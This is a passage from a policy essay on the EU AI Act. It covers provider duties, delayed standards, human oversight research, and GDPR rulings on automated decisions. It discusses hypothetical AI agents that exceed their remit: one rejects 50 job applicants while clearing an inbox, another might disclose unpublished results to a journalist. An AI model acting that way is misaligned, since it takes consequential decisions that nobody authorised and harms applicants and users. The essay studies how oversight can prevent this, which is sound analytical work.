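The provider carries most of the burden. Under Chapter III of the Act, it must:

- run a risk management process throughout the system's life, which also covers foreseeable misuse
- use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases in them
- write technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs
- give deployers instructions that explain what the system can do and where it fails
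- design the system so that people can oversee it, as Article 14 requires
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- maintain a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, check the input data they control, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must generally tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

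Several of these duties address things that went wrong in Rotterdam. A provider that examined its data properly would have questioned the unexplained zeros for native language and the crude coding of caseworkers' comments. Recipients who were told about the model would not have learned their scores, but they would have known that it was scoring them and could have asked about it.

Providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics check their own compliance. The provider compares its design, documentation and quality management with the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outside body has to examine these systems, which include those that score asylum seekers. A provider of certain biometric systems can also assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation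 that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. For regulated products such as surgical robots, the outside assessment that product law already requires before sale also covers the AI.

There are practical reasons to let providers assess their own systems. They know those systems best, and Europe may not have enough qualified assessors for every hiring tool. Fines for breaking the high-risk duties can also reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they come after the violation and depend on an authority noticing it. Self-assessment is least convincing when the people affected are the least able to complain, which is often true of asylum seekers and welfare recipients.

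### Missing standards and the new timetable

The duties are general. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, but does not specify how often a fraud score may wrongly flag someone. Technical standards are supposed to turn such words into procedures that a provider can follow. A provider that meets a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them has to work out for itself what an authority will accept.

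European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

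This was one of the main reasons for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. The EU's legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. The regulation postponed the duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

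The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An equally old system that ranks CVs for a private employer has no such deadline, so it could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its provider makes no significant design changes.

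When standards arrive, a committee can agree on how to measure the difference between two groups' error rates, but which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept will remain political questions. Amsterdam would still have had to make that kind of choice when it reweighted Smart Check, even with a standard in place. A standard might, however, make other cities test for bias before they use a model on real people.

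### Too heavy, or too narrow and too late

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act is too burdensome. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups have similar complaints about the draft guidelines and fear the Commission will classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns clients in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The cost is a serious concern for small firms, because the documentation takes roughly as much work for a product with ten customers as for one with ten thousand.

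There are reasonable replies to complaints about the burden of compliance. Most AI systems are not on the high-risk list, and most listed systems need no outside assessment. The 2026 amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies. Checks before use can cost far less than repairs afterwards, as Smart Check and Robodebt showed. The complaint about general-purpose AI is stronger, because a provider cannot usefully test one assistant for every listed use. It would be more sensible to let providers exclude those uses, as long as they enforce the exclusion.

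On the other side, European Digital Rights and many other organisations objected to the exemption before the Act passed because it lets a provider judge whether its own product needs regulating. The ban on exempting systems that profile people answers much of this objection, and registration gives outsiders something to check. But an authority still has to find wrongly exempted systems among many honest entries by reading descriptions that the providers wrote.

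The delay is harder to defend. Naranjo and Day, writing for Liberties, saw it as an attack on fundamental rights, while its supporters would answer that without standards, honest providers have to guess how to comply. That justifies delaying duties that need technical detail, such as accuracy testing. But telling people that a system is assessing them requires no technical standard, so the lack of standards is a weak reason to delay that duty. The GDPR and discrimination law still apply in the meantime, so the gap in protection is smaller than some critics imply.

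### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, often using other software, and chooses many of those actions itself. Chan and colleagues list underspecification among the features that make a system agentic, meaning that the system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how. The Act, however, requires a provider to specify a system's purpose before the system reaches the market.

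Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an AI agent to clear her inbox, which contains 60 job applications. The agent rejects 50 applicants and offers the other ten interviews. It has selected job candidates, although the owner never asked it to and its provider may never have intended it. If the provider advertised the agent for any office task, it would probably be high-risk under the Commission's approach to general-purpose systems. If the provider had clearly excluded recruitment, the owner might be responsible instead, because Article 25 treats a business as the provider when it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. She would then have to produce technical documentation for software she cannot inspect. However, it is doubtful that asking the agent to clear an inbox changes its purpose.

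The Commission's draft addresses agents by treating linked components and actions as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. It denies the exemption to a narrow task that forms part of such a system. This works well for a recruitment process designed and sold as a chain of agents, but less well when an agent assembles the chain after receiving the instruction, perhaps using tools from several companies, because nobody has assessed that combination and it may exist for only a few minutes.

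Providers could reduce the problem by making agents stop and ask before they do anything on the Annex III list. This would use the intended-purpose test better than a disclaimer does, though an agent may not detect when a task such as tidying an inbox has turned into hiring. The EU has not settled the matter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible subjects for their advice.

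### Slow losses of agency

The Act's listed purposes usually involve a specific event, such as a refused loan or a rejected application. People can also lose agency gradually, as may have happened to the auditors who relied on support systems and the users of the slanted writing assistant. Neither auditing nor general writing help is on the list, and no provider intends its product to weaken anyone's judgement. A test of intended purpose will miss most of these harms because it covers one product before sale, while the harms are changes in people over months, often caused by several products together.

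The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to Annex III, but the final Act left them out. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding life advice or companionship would probably require new legislation.

The Act's duties offer slightly more protection once a system is classed as high-risk. The provider of a diagnostic system must monitor its performance after sale, and could also test whether doctors who use it every day still read scans well without it. But the Act does not clearly require this test, and accuracy figures for doctors and software together would not show a decline in the doctors' own skill until the software failed.

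Intended purpose has a great advantage as a criterion for a preventive law because a provider can know it in advance, whereas a product's slow effects can identify it only after they have occurred. A trigger based on reach might therefore be a better supplement than one based on effects. The EU's Digital Services Act uses such a trigger, giving online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold that combined the number of users with the time they spend could cover the feed and the life-advice chatbot before anyone had proved harm, and require their providers to study regular users over time. It would also cover some harmless services, so the initial duty should be limited to a study rather than include all of Chapter III.

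## Human oversight of a system in use

Human oversight addresses algorithmic override more directly than any other duty in Chapter III of the AI Act, because it gives a person the power to intervene while a system is running. But people use the term "human oversight" for very different arrangements, from a manager who approves every decision to an engineer who reads the logs once a week.

### Gates and switches

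Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human oversight arrangements by what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would take effect, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If decisions take effect by default but the person can stop or change them, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. For example, a caseworker is in the loop if a benefits system cuts a payment only once she approves, and on the loop if it cuts the payment on Friday unless she objects. Her screen might look almost the same in both cases, but if she is off sick that week, the family loses the payment only under the second arrangement.

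One person can be both a gate and a switch. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change but picks a route that the driver can overrule. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some control over it, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory.

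Neither position amounts to oversight by itself. Baum and Laux's definition also requires a human overseer to be "systematically prepared" to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. A clerk who approves 300 files a day without reading them is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Effective oversight also needs judgement that is at least partly independent of the system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that she now assesses danger in the same way. She can still overrule it, but she may well miss the same patients it misses.

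They conclude that oversight always means being on the loop, because a gate is part of the process that needs overseeing. This doesn't quite fit the AI Act, whose terms they don't claim to interpret, since Article 14 expressly mentions systems that advise a person who then decides. But their worry is sound. A caseworker who has to approve files to keep the office running has good reason not to ask whether the system should be in use at all, so it helps to have someone else ask.

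### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 addresses the provider. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to:

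- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Some of these requirements are demanding. The Dutch officials, for example, had no way to interpret a family's risk score correctly because they could not see what it was based on. The requirement on automation bias is much weaker, since an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The article also does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

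For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, although a false match can do great harm in those settings.

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It lets the deployer organise its own resources and sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case. A deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous even when used as instructed must inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend its use. This duty could do more good than the power to reverse single outputs, because a reversal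 can leave the system running unchanged. Robodebt's administrators corrected the debts that the tribunal set aside but kept averaging everyone else's income.

### Green's two criticisms

These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the evidence on whether people can carry them out comes from older policies and from experiments. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that provide for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

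Green's main criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone to sign them. Discretion often goes wrong in practice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores supported release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Detaining more people than the scores support is not necessarily wrong, because judges have to weigh factors that the scores leave out, but the racial gap is much harder to defend. None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" involvement.

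Green also argues that a promise of oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does or whether that has any effect.

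Green's definition of oversight covers only a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his evidence mostly concerns gates. It applies less to a specialist who looks for patterns across thousands of cases.

### When an overseer adds errors

An overseer can correct most of a system's mistakes and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the overseer corrects 60 percent of the wrong ones but also reverses 10 percent of the right ones. The overseer fixes 30 errors and introduces 95, which raises the total from 50 to 115.

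| Outputs | Number | Reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 115 |

Errors rise from 50 to 115. To find the break-even point, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects and *r* the share of right outputs that she reverses. The share of errors after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. This is smaller than *e* only if

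*ec* > (1 − *e*)*r*, or equivalently *c*/*r* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

Oversight of yes-or-no outputs reduces errors only if more than half of all reversals are correct. In the example, only 30 of 125 are. When 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one, but here she is only six times as likely. If she still catches 60 percent of the errors, she can reverse at most about 3.2 percent of the right outputs before she adds more errors than she removes.

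The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. The same overseer would help a system that was wrong more than one time in seven. If the system were wrong only 1 percent of the time, she would turn 10 errors in 1,000 decisions into 103. At error rates of both 5 percent and 1 percent, someone who approved everything without looking would do better than she would. This is a problem for measuring oversight by how often people disagree with the system. Green found European and British guidance that takes roughly this approach, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often.

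However, counting errors equally can be misleading. If leaving a wrong output in place does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as reversing a right one (95 divided by 30), the overseer in the example prevents more harm than they cause. This might be true where a wrong output stops a family's income and a mistaken reversal pays someone for one month too long. A deployer could then let overseers reverse refusals but not approvals. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer that someone can eventually find out, which is reasonable for tax debts but much less so for criminal sentences.

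### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

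The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. The AI was also right 73 percent of the time at classifying pictures of birds, but people managed 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. In terms of the worked example, people who are less accurate than the system reverse too many of its right answers.

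Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis of generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data. People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results bear on that second comparison, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, the results are strikingly similar to the earlier ones, given that the two sets of studies barely overlap and the newer systems are much more capable. If AI overtakes people at more decision tasks, more oversight will take place under the conditions where human-AI combinations have done worst.

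These averages do not prove that oversight is useless. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments mostly tested gates. They also measured ordinary performance, which provides little evidence about rare disasters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three increasingly difficult things a person overseeing a system might do: take over when it fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The meta-analyses test the hardest of these. Someone who fails that test may still be able to take over, as when a pilot who normally flies worse than the autopilot takes control after it switches itself off.

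### Hiring, lending and a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. These people served as the job and loan applicants. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality.

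In summer 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third received no advice, a third received advice from a fair model, and a third received advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned participants using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair model's.

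Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that professionals choosing between two applicants agreed with the algorithm's advice in 55 percent of cases. Someone who ignored the advice would agree with it about half the time, so the professionals were not obeying it blindly. But they were no more sceptical of the biased advice than of the fair advice, and their oversight did not prevent the generic models from discriminating. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, as some participants overruled them to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for policymakers, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

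This was an artificial setting, with stakes of a few euros and a "job" of doing sums. Participants also saw only six characteristics of each applicant, all of which the generic model had too, so they had no independent way to spot a good applicant it had underrated. But a laboratory study at the University of Washington had a similar result. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with racially biased advice from a simulated AI, and their choices tended to reproduce its bias.

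### Clinicians, and staff who did catch errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People fail to act because the system gave no warning, or they follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Medicine offers the most detailed measurements of the second kind. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 percent when the suggestion was right to 45.5 percent when it was wrong.

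These figures compare good advice with bad advice and don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, also measured decisions made without advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no advice.

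Doctors can also rely on a system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to a language model, worked through written cases. Those with the model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with access may never have asked the model the right questions, so the trial was not a pure test of whether they would accept good advice.

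More recent trials have moved closer to real consultations, with mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, tested a system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information from the patient, and reported a sign of overreliance. Advice at that stage can shape which questions a physician asks, before the physician has formed an independent opinion to compare it with.

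A trial in working clinics found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians who had help from a chatbot with notes written by those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. It doesn't show that they would have noticed a dangerous mistake in its advice, and it would be unethical to test this by planting one in the care of real patients.

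The clearest evidence that staff can catch real errors comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A tool there predicts whether a child is likely to be removed from home within two years, and staff use the score when deciding which reports to investigate. Green cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that staff overruled many of the tool's errors. Staff had full discretion and presumably knew things about the reports that were not in the score. If so, they were better placed than the professionals in the hiring experiment. This would also fit the meta-analysis, since an overseer with information the system lacks is more likely to be right when she disagrees with it. The evaluation covers only one workplace, but it shows that automation bias does not always stop staff from correcting a tool's errors.

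### Training, time and authority

Training is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had received a more specific warning than most employees will get. Some recent medical studies suggest that doctors benefit more from language models when they have been trained in how AI works, but a better average score doesn't necessarily mean that they catch more of the models' mistakes.

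Giving officials time to check a system's outputs is expensive. Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week. If an official had needed 15 minutes to check each one, the work would have taken 5,000 hours a week, or about 125 people working 40 hours each. An agency that automates to save money is unlikely to hire them. Extra time also helps only if officials have something to check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so an hour spent reviewing an unexplained score may achieve very little.

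Overseers need authority in practice as well as on paper. A doctor using NarxCare is allowed to prescribe against its score, but risks her licence if she does so too often. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every reversal. Under the break-even condition, this could help if it deters careless reversals more than sound ones. But it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overruling it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would make the burden more even.

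### Interfaces, roles and tests

The evidence is inconsistent on whether explanations help overseers, as many policies expect them to. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 meta-analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its output, but this result was exploratory and not specific to catching errors. An alternative with some experimental support is to have people record a provisional decision before they see the output. They then have their own opinion to compare with it, but the work is done twice.

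Dividing the work may be better still. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight too, with one person correcting individual outputs, another looking at the system's behaviour over time and a third checking that the organisation complies with the law. An analyst with a few thousand files could have seen the bias in the early version of Amsterdam's Smart Check, which no single caseworker could have detected.

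A deployer can test any of these arrangements by mixing cases with known answers into the normal workload and counting how many wrong outputs the overseers correct and how many right ones they reverse. The break-even condition depends on these two numbers. The test would have to be fairly large, because if an overseer caught 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. She might also be more alert during a test than during normal work, especially if the planted errors are much more common than real ones.

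Even a rough measurement of whether oversight works is much better than a certificate of attendance at a training course. Articles 14 and 26 do not clearly require such a measurement, which is probably their most serious omission. Green would go further and require agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system.

### Limits set in advance for AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of actions an hour, which leaves little room for approval gates or live monitoring. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts replies, books meetings and declines unimportant requests. Approving each action could be as much work for her as answering the messages herself. If she only reviewed overall patterns occasionally, she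 might learn too late that the agent had told a journalist about unpublished results.

Baum and colleagues propose that the user control an agent beforehand by writing a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, together with conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agenda might allow the agent to decline conference invitations, forbid it to discuss unpublished work and require it to consult her before answering any journalist. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda. Unlike in ordinary product design, she sets the limits for her own situation and can keep changing them while the agent is in use.

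The business owner whose agent rejected job applicants while clearing her inbox could have written a similar rule requiring her approval before any rejection. But Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can fail. The user may not think of the rule, the system may not represent it as she meant it, the agent may not comply, or she may overlook the violation in the logs. For the most serious actions, it is safer to withhold the necessary access, for example by letting the agent draft emails but not send them, than to rely on its understanding of a rule.

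Reading the logs is also tedious. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. The researchers added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share examples with colleagues. Both features helped, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Their feedback had led to only one update of the assistant, and a better interface could not make up for that. The study covered only eight tutors in a low-stakes job, but the people who inspect agents' logs will often do much the same work.

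No trial has shown that ordinary users can write agendas that prevent serious harm. Baum and colleagues regard limits set in advance as a complement to intervention during use. Article 14 is consistent with this view, since it would still require that overseers of a high-risk agent be able to stop it.

### Responsibility, dignity and blame

A defender of oversight could accept all the evidence on errors and still want a person involved. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, notes that scholars have given oversight three aims: better performance, human agency and a way to assign responsibility. A court can question an official about a decision. Someone who loses a benefit may also care that another person considered her situation, and Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

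These are good reasons to involve someone who actually considers the case, but they do little to justify having a clerk sign without reading. Such a signature is arguably less respectful than an openly automated letter, because it gives the false impression that someone paid attention. Responsibility also presupposes some control. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets an agent's limits must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That is plausible if she chose to use the agent, but much less so if she is a junior employee whose manager assigned her a screen and a quota.

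A case in Detroit illustrates the charge that oversight shifts blame downwards. Police there arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was obviously wrong. Green recounts that all three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said on television that the investigation had failed, not the technology. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96 percent of the time. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. Goldenfein goes further and describes oversight rules as, among other things, a tool managers use to distribute liability.

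The AI Act rightly starts by placing duties on providers and deployers rather than on individual overseers, but nothing in Articles 14 and 26 stops an employer from disciplining a caseworker afterwards. It would be fairer to judge overseers by what they could see, how much time they had and what would have happened to them if they had said no. Under that test, the Detroit detective would keep some of the blame for not investigating more carefully, but most of it would fall on the people who bought the system and kept it in use.

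## The right to a human decision and to contest a machine's

Human oversight is the deployer's job, and the person whom a decision affects usually has no part in it. Several laws therefore give decision subjects rights that they can use themselves. People often refer to these loosely as a "right to a human decision", but there are four of them, and it is possible to have one without the others. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan:

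- A right not to be subject to an automated decision means that the software should not have decided alone in the first place.
- A right to human review means that she can have an employee look at her application again.
- A right to an explanation means that the bank has to tell her why it refused her.
- A right to contest means that she can argue that the refusal was wrong, before someone who has to consider her argument and can change the result.

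If the software merges a loan applicant's records with those of a debtor who has the same name, an employee who reviews the file without hearing from her may well repeat the mistake. A loan officer who made the original decision instead of the software might have made it too. An explanation would tell her about the mix-up, but she would still have no loan if she could not contest the refusal. Contesting it without an explanation would leave her to guess what to argue.

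The right to contest a decision also depends on what a person may dispute. A record that mixes up two people is easy to correct because nobody wants to defend it. It is much harder to argue that a bank's model is wrong to mark down people who move house often, since the employee who hears the complaint rarely has the power to change the model. Robodebt recipients had the same problem, because they could send in payslips but the error was in how the scheme averaged their income.

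### What Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The EU Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke the right for it to apply. This matters because most people never find out that software decided their case.

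There are three exceptions. A deployer may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

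The contract exception depends on the meaning of "necessary". In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted the word to mean that no less intrusive method would be effective. A firm with tens of thousands of applications for one job might meet that test, but a bank with enough loan officers to read its applications might not.

The word "solely" has been harder to interpret. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines reject a literal reading, which would let any deployer escape the prohibition by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases.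 A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

That ruling helps drivers because it made the company prove what its employees had done. It is less useful when employees read the files but still follow the system, as the research on automation bias suggests many will. Such a decision isn't solely automated in any ordinary sense, even if the software effectively determined it.

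### When a score is itself a decision

The EU Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

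The Court asked whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect, the referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

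The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

Under *SCHUFA*, a rule that seemed to cover only the replacement of human decision-makers also covers many cases in which they defer to a score. The test depends on how closely the outcome follows the score, so a court does not have to find out what a loan officer was thinking. But it leaves a lot of room for argument. A bank that refuses 95 of every 100 people with low scores is surely drawing strongly on the scores. If it refuses 60, the answer is unclear, and the score may have been decisive for many of those 60. A bank may also follow a score closely because the score is good, as it might follow any good advice,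 but the ruling does not exempt good scores.

The ruling also makes it more complicated to contest a refused loan. The bank cannot recalculate the score and SCHUFA's staff cannot grant the loan, so an applicant may have to persuade SCHUFA to correct the score and then persuade the bank to lend.

### What counts as an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Court had to decide what that phrase requires.

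It held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A lender could say, for example, that the applicant would have qualified with €200 more in monthly income. The script that the Finnish bank OP gave its employee would fall well short of this standard.

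A company also cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot bypass this weighing with a general rule excluding access.

An explanation of how different data would have changed the result helps people plan, which was Vaassen's main reason for wanting explanations. It is less helpful to someone who wants to contest the decision. The applicant learns that another €200 of income would have been enough, but not whether the lender was right to set the threshold there. Dozens of such explanations may be true, and the lender can choose the least embarrassing one. It might tell an applicant about her income without mentioning that a different postcode would also have been enough.

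Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated, as in the common case where a caseworker reads a score and then signs the decision. The affected person can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

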